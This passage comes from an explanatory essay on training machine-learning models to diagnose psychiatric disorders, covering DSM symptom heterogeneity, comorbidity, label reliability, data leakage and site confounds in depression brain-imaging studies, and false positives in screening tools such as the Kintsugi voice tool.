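The count for PTSD is far higher because the DSM-5 sets a minimum for each of four groups of symptoms. A patient needs at least one of five intrusion symptoms, such as flashbacks (31 ways), at least one of two kinds of avoidance (3 ways), at least two of seven changes in thinking and mood (120 ways) and at least two of six signs of arousal (57 ways). Multiplying these gives 636,120 combinations. The previous edition allowed 79,794, according to *636,120 Ways to Have Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (Galatzer-Levy and Bryant, 2013).

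| Disorder | Symptom combinations | Kappa in the DSM-5 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 42 | 0.20 |
| Major depression (adults) | 227 | 0.28 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 256 | 0.54 |
| PTSD | 636,120 | 0.67 |

Agreement between clinicians rises with the number of combinations. With only four disorders, this is probably a coincidence, but it shows that clinicians can agree fairly well on a category whose members may have little in common.

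Two people with depression can share only one symptom. For example, one may have low mood, weight loss, insomnia, agitation and fatigue, while the other has loss of interest, guilt, poor concentration, suicidal thoughts and fatigue. Any two patients must share at least one criterion because the diagnosis requires five of nine, but if that criterion is disturbed sleep, one may sleep too little and the other too much. *Transdiagnostic Approaches to Mental Health Problems* counts 16,400 symptom profiles when such variants are listed separately.

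A third person has all of the first patient's symptoms except fatigue and so falls one short of the diagnosis. This person differs from the first patient on one symptom out of nine, while the two patients differ on eight. A network trained on these labels has to put the two patients in one class and the third person in the other.

*Depression is not a consistent syndrome* (Fried and Nesse, 2015) found 1,030 different symptom profiles among 3,703 outpatients entering STAR*D, a trial of depression treatments. This exceeds the 227 combinations possible under the nine diagnostic criteria because the profiles drew finer distinctions than the criteria do. Of these profiles, 501 belonged to one patient each. The most common covered only 1.8% of the patients, according to *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research*.

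Counting symptom profiles makes depression look more varied than it is, though. In *Unveiling the Structure in Mental Disorder Presentations*, Spiller, Duek and colleagues (2024) analysed the symptoms of 155,474 people with depression, PTSD, generalized anxiety or probable schizophrenia, and found that a few combinations were common and most were very rare. According to the National Elf Service's *The many faces of mental disorders*, the depression data contained 222 combinations, nearly all the possible ones, but the ten most common covered 55.4% of the people. For PTSD, the ten most common covered 70.4%. In a community survey, *Understanding symptom profiles of depression with the PHQ-9 in a community sample*, a quarter of the people who scored as depressed had all nine symptoms.

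Spiller and colleagues inferred most of the diagnoses from questionnaires, and most of the people were American veterans, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The pattern probably does, since symptoms such as fatigue and poor concentration tend to occur together. A network's training data will therefore include many people with the common combinations but only a few with each rare one. Its average accuracy could look respectable even if it did badly on the 45% of people with rarer combinations, so developers should report results for that group separately.

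### Shared symptoms and multiple diagnoses

Forbes, Neo and colleagues (2023), in *Elemental psychopathology*, measured how often symptoms repeat across diagnoses in the DSM-5. They split the criteria for 202 adult diagnoses and subtypes into 1,419 symptoms, then used human coders and a language-processing program to find the ones with the same meaning. This left 628 distinct symptoms. Only 231 appear under more than one diagnosis, but they account for 72% of the original 1,419. Insomnia appears under 22 diagnoses and difficulty concentrating under 17. Every symptom of major depression and every symptom in the bipolar chapter also appears in another chapter.

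Forbes and colleagues deliberately left out causes, duration and course, which distinguish many disorders in the manual. A PTSD diagnosis, for instance, requires a traumatic event, which a clinician can ask about. A network given a minute of speech may receive little information beyond the shared symptoms.

Many patients also have more than one disorder, which clinicians call comorbidity. Montero-Espinoza cites figures that about 45% of diagnosed patients meet the criteria for at least two. In a survey of Canadian military personnel and veterans, *Lifetime Prevalence and Comorbidity of Mental Disorders*, 79.6% of people who had ever had PTSD and 83.3% of those with generalized anxiety disorder had also had a major depressive episode.

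In *Poor Separation of Clinical Symptom Profiles by DSM-5 Disorder Criteria*, Newson, Pastukh and Thiagarajan (2021) asked 107,349 adults online about 47 symptoms and applied approximate DSM rules for ten disorders. Of those who met the rule for any disorder, 62.7% met the rules for more than one. Some of this overlap comes from the rules, because the one for bipolar disorder simply added mood swings to the one for depression. Everyone who met the bipolar rule therefore also met the depression rule, though a clinician would have diagnosed only bipolar disorder.

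Newson and colleagues also compared people symptom by symptom. On average, two people who both met the criteria for depression differed on 41.3% of the 47 symptoms, and a person who met the criteria for depression differed from one who met those for anxiety on 41.6%. They conclude that the DSM criteria separate people no better than random grouping does.

A network might still be able to separate the disorders. If everyone in one group heard voices and nobody in the other did, a single question would tell the groups apart perfectly, yet it would add only 1/47, or about 2 percentage points, to the average difference between them. The averages show that most symptoms help little in telling disorders apart, but a few others could be enough.

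### Training on one label or several

Many networks that choose between disorders are trained on data with one label per person, and their probabilities for the possible diagnoses add up to 1. Suppose 100 people all meet the criteria for both depression and generalized anxiety, and the network can't tell their recordings apart. If clinicians recorded depression as the main diagnosis for 60 of them and anxiety for the other 40, the average training penalty is lowest when the network outputs 0.6 for depression and 0.4 for anxiety.

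A clinician would naturally read that output as doubt about which disorder the patient has, but every one of these patients has both. The network would produce the same output for a group in which 60 people had only depression and 40 had only anxiety. Its measured accuracy on the patients with both can't exceed 60%, even though each answer marked wrong names a disorder the patient has.

Multi-label training gives every diagnosis its own output between 0 and 1 and its own yes-or-no label. The training program calculates a penalty for each diagnosis and adds the penalties together. If the dataset records both depression and anxiety for all 100 people, the network can output 1 for each.

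However, someone has to assess every person for every disorder. In the earlier example of the veteran, one clinician diagnosed four disorders and another diagnosed only PTSD. The second clinician's record would code the other three disorders as absent, and the network would learn that clinician's habit of stopping at one diagnosis.

A multi-label network that is right about each of five disorders 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets the full list right for only 59% of people (0.9⁵). Morgado cites a deep-learning model that used national registers and genetic data to predict schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, ADHD, autism and depression, with AUCs between 0.71 and 0.82. Those figures don't show how often the model misclassified one disorder as another.

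A developer can avoid overlapping diagnoses by excluding anyone who has a second one. If 45% of a clinic's patients do, the study covers only the other 55%, who are probably easier to classify.

### Why healthy volunteers are an easy comparison

Suppose a network has learned only to detect a tired voice. It gives a positive result for 80% of people with depression, 80% of people with an anxiety disorder and 20% of healthy volunteers. Its balanced accuracy is 80% in a study comparing depressed patients with healthy volunteers, but 50%, no better than chance, in a study comparing depressed patients with anxious patients. The first study could not reveal the problem because nobody in it had an anxiety disorder.

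Real networks may also pick up poor sleep, medication or general distress, which are common to many disorders. Morgado reports that models trained to detect eating disorders also detected alcohol use disorder and depression, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.93. He sees this as consistent with shared underlying risks, but the models could equally have learned the signs of being unwell, or of being a patient. Either way, a positive result from such a model is poor evidence that someone has an eating disorder in particular.

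Distinguishing bipolar disorder from major depression is a harder but useful test. About 60% of people with bipolar disorder are first diagnosed with major depression, according to National Elf Service's *Inside the diagnostic grey zone*, which reviews a 2025 study by Calesella and colleagues at a hospital in Milan. The researchers scanned the resting brains of 63 patients with bipolar depression, 62 with major depression and 76 healthy volunteers. They trained several support vector machines, each on a different kind of measurement from the scans, to tell the two patient groups apart.

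Only one of the models beat chance. It had a balanced accuracy of 66.2%, an AUC of 0.71 and a sensitivity of 69% for bipolar disorder. At these rates, it would have recognised about 44 of the 63 bipolar patients and wrongly classified about 23 of the 62 others as bipolar. These results may be optimistic, since luck accounts for some of the best model's lead over the others. Van Oosterzee cites a study that used the same type of scan to separate depressed patients from healthy people with 79% to 83% accuracy. The samples and methods differed, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much harder it is to distinguish bipolar patients from the others.

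Wrong labels could explain part of the poor result. If so many people with bipolar disorder are first misdiagnosed, the "major depression" group in almost any dataset will include some of them, and a model that correctly identified them as bipolar would be marked wrong. Doctors also confuse other pairs of diagnoses, as the written schizophrenia cases showed.

### Can a model improve on the DSM?

Van Oosterzee thinks models trained on DSM categories have little to offer patients. She argues that the categories describe observable symptoms and are poor at predicting how a patient will fare or which treatment will work, and that getting the same diagnosis from a brain scan would not improve those predictions.

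Van Oosterzee argues that if a network discovered something psychiatrists can't see, such as a disease process behind some of the symptoms, nobody would know. Suppose 40% of people labelled depressed have an undiscovered brain disease, as do 10% of people labelled healthy. A network that detected the disease perfectly would have a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90% for depression, giving a balanced accuracy of 65%. A network that only detected tired voices would score higher. To recognise that the first network was better, researchers would need labels based on the disease itself, which don't exist.

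She seems right about discovery, but her conclusion that such models bring no real benefit is harder to accept, since some of the categories are useful as they are. In Psychiatric Times' *Our Closing Argument in Defense of Psychiatric Diagnosis*, Pies and Ruffalo call psychiatric categories "practical kinds", the psychologist Peter Zachar's term for stable patterns that clinicians can identify with varying success. They concede that agreement on diagnosing major depression is low, but they cite evidence that a schizophrenia diagnosis predicts how patients are doing 13 years later. Pies also describes patients whose lives improved greatly on lithium after they were diagnosed with bipolar disorder.

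The value of a model that reproduces DSM diagnoses depends on the disorder. A model that reliably spotted bipolar disorder in people being treated for depression could change their treatment years earlier, even if the category itself stayed the same. Van Oosterzee claims that faster diagnosis would not improve outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with the 60% who first receive a wrong diagnosis. She is more convincing about depression and anxiety disorders, where the treatments overlap, and she notes that recovery rates with cognitive behavioural therapy are similar across diagnoses. She also accepts that a model could help as a second opinion or where no trained clinician is available.

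Others hope that machine learning will replace the categories instead of copying them. Starke, Elger and De Clercq (2023) interviewed 15 German and Swiss experts for *Machine learning and its impact on psychiatric nosology*. A few were optimistic that this could happen with enough data, but most were sceptical. One pointed out that reduced grey matter in the frontal lobe might accompany depression or schizophrenia, so it can't define either. Another said that researchers train their algorithms on existing diagnoses, so they can't expect the algorithms to produce new ones.

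The second objection doesn't apply to clustering, in which a program groups similar patients without seeing any diagnoses. (Van Oosterzee limits her argument to models trained on labels.) *DSM Disorders Disappear in Statistical Clustering of Psychiatric Symptoms* describes an analysis in which clustering by symptoms broke many familiar disorders up into smaller syndromes or merged them into larger clusters. But a program will find clusters in almost any data, so researchers need an independent reason to prefer the new groups.

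The best reason to group patients across diagnoses would be that the groups predict something that matters to patients. Starke and colleagues mention a study that used deep learning to find subgroups that cut across depression, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia and seemed to respond differently to medication, though they say the result needs replication. Van Oosterzee wants developers to skip the categories and predict outcomes directly, such as a suicide attempt or the response to an antidepressant. Researchers can check those labels against what later happens, which they can't do with a diagnosis of depression.

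### Symptoms and dimensions as targets

A developer can also train a network to predict how severe a person's symptoms are. Two research programmes offer ways to organise these scores. The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) groups symptoms that tend to occur together into levels, from narrow symptoms such as insomnia up to broad dimensions. Researchers using the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), from the US National Institute of Mental Health, start from biological and behavioural processes and try to explain mental illness as a disturbance in them.

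Scores are usually more reliable than diagnoses. Schöttner Sieler, Golay and colleagues (2025), in *A dimensional approach to psychosis*, cite evidence of this for mental disorders in general and for psychosis in particular. Much of the gain is simple arithmetic. If one clinician counts five symptoms of depression and another counts four, their diagnoses conflict completely, while their scores differ by one point. For scores that follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.8 between two interviews, calling the top half "depressed" gives a kappa of

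(2/π) × arcsin(0.8) = 0.59.

The interviewers are exactly as good as before. The cut-off throws away the information that most of their disagreements were small.

Better reliability does not guarantee better predictions, and there is less evidence about prediction. Schöttner Sieler and colleagues reduced 16 measures from 156 patients with psychotic disorders to three dimensions: cognition, depression with negative symptoms such as withdrawal, and thought disorder. Together they explained 38% to 42% of the variation in three ratings of how well the patients were functioning. This association is strong, but it was measured in the same patients used to derive the dimensions. Two of the three ratings also partly reflect symptom severity, so some association was bound to appear. A better test would use the dimensions to predict how well new patients are functioning a year later and compare those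 predictions with ones based on their diagnoses.

Van Oosterzee points out that her objection also applies to HiTOP, because its dimensions are still summaries of symptoms with no independent check. It might not apply to RDoC, since researchers could look for the underlying process directly, but she expects that working out the biology could take decades. The DSM also repeats symptoms across diagnoses. Forbes and colleagues note that diagnoses with shared symptoms will appear related in the data, which may make HiTOP's broad dimensions seem better supported than they are.

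Questionnaires can measure the same symptom differently, as Montero-Espinoza shows with anhedonia, the loss of pleasure. The same person can count as having it on one questionnaire and not on another. The widely known Chapman scales were deliberately designed to exclude the anhedonia that comes with depression. A network trained on those scores would learn something different from one trained on a depression questionnaire, although both developers might say that their model detects anhedonia.

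Clinics that scored patients on dimensions would still need cut-offs, because doctors have to decide whether to prescribe an antidepressant and insurers have to decide whether to pay. One expert interviewed by Starke and colleagues suggested describing each patient by a profile of dimensions and setting a cut-off for treatment on the depression dimension. The disagreements that the score had avoided would return for patients near the cut-off. But a clinic could set one cut-off for a follow-up call and a higher one for medication, and a doctor could see that a patient had missed the higher one by a single point.

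Clinicians already use dimensions for personality disorders, which the ICD-11 now describes that way. For most other conditions, hospitals will probably keep recording categories for years. Fried (2026) argues that no single classification can serve clinicians, researchers and policymakers equally well. Developers collecting new data can avoid choosing a single classification by recording the answer to every symptom question, including those asked after the diagnosis was clear. They can then train a network on the diagnosis, the symptoms or a severity score.

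## Finding out whether labels or data limit accuracy

Suppose a network detects depression from brain scans with 60% accuracy. The labels may be wrong so often that even a good model would score badly, the scans may contain few signs of depression, or both may be true. More careful diagnosis would help in the first case but do little in the second. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly with brain imaging, where several teams have pooled scans of thousands of people. They first found that many published accuracies were too high.

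### Small test sets

In *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, Flint and colleagues used structural MRI scans, which show the size and shape of brain regions, from a 2018 competition in which 49 teams tried to tell depressed patients from healthy volunteers. The teams' models reached 60% to 65% accuracy on a large test set, while many smaller studies had reported 80% or more.

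Flint and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of each size from 4 to 150 people, then trained and tested a support vector machine on each sample. Accuracy was 61% on all 1,868 people, but ranged from 10% to 95% on samples of 20 and from 35% to 81% on samples of 100.

They then varied the training and test sets separately and found that small test sets had caused the inflated scores. A model trained on 1,254 people and tested on random groups of 20 scored 70% or more in 30% of the groups. When they trained on 20 people and tested on 300, no model scored above 69%.

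The size of this effect follows from a standard formula. If a model's true accuracy is *a* and the test set has *n* people, chance alone typically moves the score by about

√[*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*].

For a model with a true accuracy of 61%, the standard error of measured accuracy is about 11 percentage points when it is tested on 20 people, 5 with 100 and 1.5 with 1,000. Chance lowers scores as often as it raises them, but journals are more likely to publish the high ones. If many teams each test such a model on 20 people, about 28% of the teams will measure an accuracy of 70% or more. If only those teams publish, the average published accuracy will be 74%.

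### Leakage

Leakage is the use of any information from the test set during training. It occurs when the same person appears in both sets, but it can be harder to spot when researchers have used the test set to choose which measurements to give the model.

Suppose each scan yields 10,000 measurements, none of them related to depression. About 100 will differ between patients and volunteers at the 1% significance level by chance. If the researchers pick those 100 using everybody's scans and then set aside a test group, the test group's scans will have influenced the choice. The model will seem accurate on the test group, although it would score about 50% on new people.

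Nested cross-validation avoids this:

1. Divide the people into ten groups and set one aside for testing.
2. Choose the measurements and settings using only the other nine groups, comparing the options on people held back from within those nine.
3. Train a model with the best settings on all nine groups, and score it once on the test group.
4. Repeat until every group has served as the test group, then average the ten scores.

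### Models that recognise the scanner

Even this procedure doesn't help if the model can detect where a scan came from. *Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning* (Belov, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues, 2024) pooled structural brain measurements from 5,365 people in 30 cohorts worldwide, including 2,288 people with depression. When every site contributed people to both the training and test sets, the best model had a balanced accuracy of 64%. When the models were tested only on sites left out of training, balanced accuracy was between 50% and 53%.

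The share of patients varied greatly between sites. At the largest site, 310 of 1,229 people had depression, while four sites supplied only patients. A program using only the site each scan came from could label everyone "depressed" at sites where patients were the majority and "healthy" elsewhere. Based on the published counts, its balanced accuracy would be 66%, which is higher than that of the best real model.

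Belov and colleagues checked this explanation by equalising the numbers of patients and volunteers at each site, and accuracy fell from 61% to 53%. They also tried ComBat, a program that adjusts the measurements so that all sites have a similar average and spread, and got about 52%. They acknowledge that ComBat may also have removed some real signs of depression. But accuracy at unseen sites was just as low without it, and models trained and tested within a single large site scored 50% to 55%.

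The 61% from the competition data may have the same weakness. Flint and colleagues combined two studies, one with 724 patients and 285 volunteers and the other with 582 patients and 649 volunteers. They dropped patients at random until the total numbers of patients and volunteers were equal, but a program could still have scored about 62% using only which study each person came from. They report that differences between scanners had a negligible effect. Their finding about small test sets holds either way, because a program that guessed at random showed the same pattern.

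Functional MRI tracks changes in blood flow, which researchers use to measure how closely activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. Gallo, El-Gazzar and colleagues (2023), in *Functional connectivity signatures of major depressive disorder*, analysed functional scans of 3,377 people from two large collections, one Chinese and one international. Their models, which included neural networks designed for data about connections, averaged 61% accuracy, compared with 84% in an earlier meta-analysis of small studies. Models trained on one collection and tested on the other scored 53% to 56%.

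### Better labels and millions of models

Winter, Blanke and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder*, tried to remove as many of these faults as they could. They recruited 856 patients with current or past depression and 945 healthy volunteers at two German universities with identical protocols. They gave everyone a SCID interview and used nested cross-validation throughout.

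Winter and colleagues counted 2.4 million models in their 2023 preprint and 4 million in the published version. According to the preprint's supplement, the 2.4 million came from only 330 combinations of settings, each trained about 100 times on every pairing of 12 versions of the imaging data with six groups of participants. None of the models was a deep neural network.

Balanced accuracy ranged from 48.1% to 62.0%. The best results for each kind of input were:

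| Input | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Structural MRI | 55.3% |
| Diffusion imaging (the brain's wiring) | 54.9% |
| Functional MRI while matching faces | 55.6% |
| Functional MRI at rest, single model | 61.5% |
| Functional MRI at rest, several models voting | 62.0% |
| Genetic risk score for depression | 58.4% |
| Questionnaire on childhood maltreatment | 70.5% |
| Questionnaire on social support | 70.6% |

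Combining all the kinds of scan did not improve accuracy. Leaving out the patients who had fully recovered did not improve it either, even though a past diagnosis is a doubtful label for a scan of someone who is now well.

### Correcting for unreliable labels

To see whether label errors could explain the low scores, Winter and colleagues assumed a label reliability of 0.28, the kappa for depression in the DSM-5 field trials, and applied the attenuation formula. For the model with 61.5% accuracy, the formula raises the correlation from 0.23 to 0.23 / √0.28 = 0.43, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 72%. Winter and colleagues used a version that allows for unequal class sizes and got 71.8%. The corrected accuracy for a voting model was 73.4%.

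Yet Winter and colleagues write in the preprint that performance "does not substantially improve" under perfect reliability, and in the published abstract that it "did not significantly improve". Both statements are hard to reconcile with a gain of ten points, which nearly doubles the model's lead over chance. They make more sense if they are about usefulness in a clinic. At 72%, with errors equally common in both directions, the model would miss 28 of every 100 patients and wrongly flag 28 of every 100 volunteers, even though telling patients from healthy volunteers is the easy version of the task.

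The correction is also generous, because 0.28 measures agreement between ordinary clinicians who separately interviewed a clinic's usual mix of patients. Winter and colleagues treat it as a lower bound, and structured interviews usually produce better agreement. The German volunteers also had no history of mental illness, so the study contained few borderline cases. The next table uses the rough calculation above to show how the correction shrinks as the assumed reliability rises. The last column gives the score that a perfect model would get against such labels.

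| Assumed reliability | Corrected accuracy of the 61.5% model | Score of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 72% | 76% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 85% |
| 0.70 | 64% | 92% |
| 1.00 | 61.5% | 100% |

The model falls 38.5 points short of a perfect score. Label errors in the test set account for about ten of those points if reliability is 0.28 and about two if it is 0.70, so most of the shortfall has another cause.

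One possible cause is that the models were also trained on imperfect labels, which the correction ignores. Under the guarantee for random label errors described earlier, the number of examples needed grows with 1/kappa when the classes are equal. At a kappa of 0.28, the 1,331 people with usable resting-state scans would be equivalent to only about 370 people with perfect labels. Better training labels might therefore have produced a better model, but the calculation can't show how much better.

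### What the questionnaires reveal

The two questionnaires are better evidence about the labels than any simulation. A single score for childhood maltreatment or social support predicted the diagnosis with about 70.5% accuracy. Random label errors lower the measured accuracy of every predictor, so if they had limited the scans to 62%, the questionnaires should have scored low too. The labels evidently allowed an accuracy of at least about 70.5%.

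However, the interview and the questionnaires both depend on what people say about themselves. Someone who describes everything bleakly may be wrongly diagnosed with depression and also report an unhappy childhood and unsupportive friends. Matching that wrong label would raise the measured accuracy of the questionnaires but not of the scans. The study doesn't show how much of the nine-point gap comes from this.

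Winter and colleagues also trained 100 models on resampled data and counted how often each person was misclassified. The models made fewer errors on patients with more severe symptoms, but the correlation was only −0.15 or −0.20, depending on the symptom scale. Either the labels or the data could explain this, since mild cases are more likely to have wrong labels and may also show less in a scan. The models also made fewer errors on patients taking more medication (correlation −0.21), so they may partly have been detecting the drugs' effects.

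### When researchers blame the labels

Easley, Luo and colleagues (2025) attribute more of the accuracy limit to the labels in *Opaque ontology*. They used UK Biobank, a large British health study that has scanned tens of thousands of volunteers. They took 17 groups of ICD-10 diagnoses, some psychiatric and some neurological, and matched each person with a diagnosis to a healthy control of the same sex and similar age.

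Easley and colleagues' models could reliably identify only demyelinating diseases, such as multiple sclerosis, from structural scans, with 68% accuracy. That result was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for all 20 sets of inputs they tried, which left depression as the only diagnosis the models classified above chance. Their best accuracy for depression was 58%, using social and lifestyle data, and models using some functional scans also beat chance. Another model had to choose among all 17 diagnostic groups and the healthy controls. It misclassified 92% of people, compared with 94% for random guessing.

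The same kinds of brain measurement distinguished people aged 67 to 70 from people aged 40 to 42 with 90% to 94% accuracy. Easley and colleagues take this as a sign that the scans and methods are sound and that the ICD-10 diagnoses are unreliable targets. They concede that the chosen measurements or algorithms may have been inadequate.

The age test does show that the method works. But age differs from a diagnosis because researchers can record it almost without error and because it changes the brain a great deal. The method could therefore predict age well and diagnoses poorly even if the diagnoses were correct, just as a bathroom scale can tell adults from toddlers but can't detect depression.

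It is possible to work out how bad the labels would have to be. Suppose that scans revealed depression as clearly as they reveal age, with 94% accuracy, and that random label errors alone pulled the score down to 58%. Then

(2 × 0.94 − 1) × (1 − 2*e*) = 2 × 0.58 − 1,

which gives an error rate *e* of 41%. Labels that poor would be little better than coin tosses.

The UK Biobank labels are certainly weak. Software converted hospital and family doctors' records into ICD-10 codes, and Easley and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion is imprecise. The codes may also be out of date by the time of the scan, or missing for people who never sought help. The social and lifestyle data also predicted depression much less well than the German questionnaires did, as one would expect if the British labels were worse. (The comparison is a little unfair, because Easley and colleagues had removed the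 questions about mood and matched the groups on age and sex.)

Still, the codes for demyelinating diseases came from the same records, and the models apparently detected some signal with only 125 patients. Codes can work, at least to some extent, when a disease visibly damages the brain. For depression, the German study had better labels, from diagnostic interviews, and structural scans reached about 55% accuracy, compared with roughly chance level in UK Biobank. The samples and methods differed, but using interviews instead of record codes doesn't seem to have improved accuracy much.

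### Larger samples and deeper networks

A deep network might find patterns that simpler models miss. Goya-Maldonado, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Classification of major depressive disorder using vertex-wise brain sulcal depth*, using structural scans of 7,012 people from 31 sites. They gave the network the thickness, curvature and folding depth of the brain's surface at about 75,000 points, rather than averages for whole brain regions. On unseen sites, the network's balanced accuracy was 51%, compared with 53% for a support vector machine.

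With all sites mixed, the network scored 58% before ComBat harmonisation and 56% after it, while the support vector machine fell from 55% to 48%. The network was probably relying on site-specific patterns that ComBat does not adjust. If so, networks still need to be tested at new sites even when the data have been harmonised.

The study's size also makes it less likely that noisy training labels explain the low accuracy. Even at a reliability of 0.28, labels for 7,012 people would be about as useful for training as 2,000 perfect ones. That should be enough to learn any strong, simple sign of depression, if structural scans contained one.

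Functional scans have done better. Su, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Site Transfer Classification of Major Depressive Disorder*, trained a graph network, which treats brain regions as connected points, on 3,335 people from 33 sites. They report several accuracies:

- 65.6% with people from all sites mixed.
- 62.1% on sites the network had never seen.
- 66.8% after further training on labelled people from the site in question, which a new clinic would have to supply.
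- 70.1% after also choosing, for each site, the point in training at which accuracy was highest.

The abstract gives the last figure. Choosing the best moment to stop training makes a model look better than it is, unless the researchers test it on people whose data did not inform that choice. The 62.1% is the best guide for a clinic that wants to use the network as it stands. Su and colleagues put the usual clinical requirement at more than 80%. Their method identified people's sex with 87% accuracy. Like the age test, this result shows that the method can find a strong pattern.

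*Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health*, from March 2026, reports the highest recent results. The researchers combined several graph networks and tested the combination on 17 sites, leaving one out of training at a time. Accuracy ranged from 54% to 85%, with a simple average of 67%, which rose to 73% after ComBat. The 73% may be inflated, depending on how ComBat treated the site left out. Researchers can set ComBat to preserve differences linked to diagnosis, and if they give it the test patients' diagnoses for this purpose, those diagnoses leak into the inputs.

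For structural scans, the evidence suggests that the data limit accuracy more than the labels do. These scans seem to contain almost no usable information about who has a diagnosis of depression. Functional scans contain some, and label errors may make that amount look slightly smaller than it is.

Correcting for reliability doesn't address whether the diagnosis is a sensible thing to look for, since people with depression can have very different symptoms and perhaps different diseases. Researchers have tried narrower groups, such as patients on medication or those with repeated episodes, and gained little accuracy. Gallo and colleagues tried to predict symptom severity instead of the diagnosis, and their best model explained at most 7% of the variation. There could still be a biological subtype that none of these groupings picks out.

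### What to ask of a brain-imaging result

Someone reading a paper that reports an impressive accuracy, or that blames a poor one on the labels, should look for the following:

- **A large enough test set.** With 100 people and an accuracy near 60%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way. Getting it down to 3 points takes about 1,000 people.
- **No choices made with test data.** This covers selecting measurements, filling in missing values, harmonising sites, adjusting settings and deciding when to stop training.
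- **Results from unseen sites, listed site by site.** The paper should also give the number of patients and volunteers at each site, so that readers can work out what a program would score by knowing the site alone.
- **An easy target for comparison.** If the same inputs can't predict age or sex, something is wrong with the scans or the method. If they can, the diagnosis may still be invisible in them.
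- **A cheap predictor tested against the same labels.** A questionnaire that beats the scans is a sign that the labels aren't the main obstacle, provided that it doesn't simply repeat questions from the diagnostic interview.
- **A measured reliability.** Researchers who correct for label errors should use a kappa from their own participants, or show results for a range of values, and print the uncorrected accuracy alongside.
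- **A trial with better labels.** The most direct test is to keep the scans and improve the diagnoses. If the German labels really had a reliability of 0.28 and errors were independent, scoring the same 61.5% model against the majority verdict of three interviewers should raise its accuracy to about 66%. If the score stayed where it was in a large test set, unreliable labels would be a poor explanation for it.

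## Counting false positives in screening

Suppose a model detects depression with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and a clinic uses it on 1,000 people, 100 of whom have depression. The model correctly flags 80 of the 100. It also wrongly flags 20% of the other 900, which is 180 people. Only 80 of the 260 positive results are right, so the PPV is 31%. In general,

PPV = (*sensitivity* × *prevalence*) / [*sensitivity* × *prevalence* + (1 − *specificity*) × (1 − *prevalence*)].

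The same model gives very different results as prevalence changes:

| People with the disorder, per 1,000 | True positives | False positives | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 196 | 8% |
| 50 | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 200 | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |

A shortcut for mental calculation is to multiply the odds of having the disorder by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 4 here. At 10% prevalence, the odds are 1 to 9 before the test and 4 to 9 after a positive result.

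Developers often recruit about as many people with a disorder as without it, which puts their studies in the bottom row. A clinic belongs in a much higher row because fewer of its patients have the disorder. *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) pooled data from 100 studies. Between 9% and 15% of the primary-care patients had major depression, depending on the type of interview. In the older studies of family doctors, the figure was nearer 20%. Screening is meant for people who haven't been diagnosed yet, so 10% seems the better guess for a family doctor's practice, but the PPV at 20% is also worth calculating.

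### Clear cases and healthy volunteers

The calculation so far assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when a model moves from a study to a clinic. They usually fall if the study compared clearly ill patients with healthy volunteers.

Suppose a network flags 90% of people with severe depression, 60% of people with mild depression, 5% of people with no problems, and 40% of people who are not depressed but are grieving, anxious or physically ill. A study of severe cases and healthy volunteers would find a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, which give a PPV of 67% at 10% prevalence. But suppose a clinic has the same prevalence, half of its depressed patients are mild cases, and a third of its other patients are grieving, anxious or ill. The same network would then have a sensitivity of 75%, a specificity of 83% and a PPV of 33%.

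*ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages* describes a study of this kind, with 160 Brazilians who either had major depression or were healthy controls. The highest accuracy among seven models was 92% for women and 80% for men.

### The Kintsugi voice tool

The best-known evaluation of a voice-based tool is *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool to Detect Signals* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025), published in the Annals of Family Medicine, a journal for primary-care doctors. The study tested software from Kintsugi, a Californian company that employed three of the five researchers. They recruited participants through Reddit, Craigslist, Facebook and Instagram, not doctors' surgeries, and paid them $5 each to fill in the PHQ-9 and answer the question "How was your day?" for at least 25 seconds. Of the 85,530 people who enrolled,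 14,898 met the criteria and sent a usable recording.

The paper's supplement, *Mazur Supplemental Materials* (2025), describes the tool as a four-layer neural network trained with PHQ-9 scores as labels. The researchers trained it on 10,442 people and tested it on another 4,456, counting a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more as depression. Sensitivity was 71.3% and specificity 73.5%. The reported positive predictive value (PPV) was 69.3%, but just over 45% of the participants had scores in the depressed range. At 10% prevalence, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 23%, with 71 true and 239 false positives per 1,000 people.

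Those figures leave out 920 people, about 21% of the evaluation group, for whom the tool gave no answer and recommended further evaluation. If depressed and healthy patients are equally likely to get this result, then of 1,000 patients at a clinic, about 206 would get no answer, 57 would be true positives and 189 would be false positives. A doctor who followed up everyone without a clear negative would have to assess 452 people, including 77 of the 100 with depression. A random selection of 452 patients would include about 45 of the 100, so the tool helps, but not by much for a clinic that doesn't have the capacity to assess nearly half its patients.

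The tool also performed very differently for women and men, which the average figures don't show. It detected 74% of the women who scored as depressed but only 59% of the men, and it wrongly flagged 31% of the other women and 16% of the other men. Mazur and colleagues suggest that the tool was trained on too few men, and they cite research showing that a model can learn to treat a masculine voice as a sign of good health.

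Kintsugi then began a study with a better reference diagnosis. The company's registry entry describes a plan to compare the tool with a SCID-5 interview in up to 1,000 American adults. Kintsugi's founder, Grace Chang, presents this study as validation in *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, a set of slides for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but gives no sensitivity or specificity from it. She argues that one shouldn't expect too much. She assigns the SCID-5 a kappa of 0.28 and puts the lower bound for a perfect model at 75% for both sensitivity and specificity.

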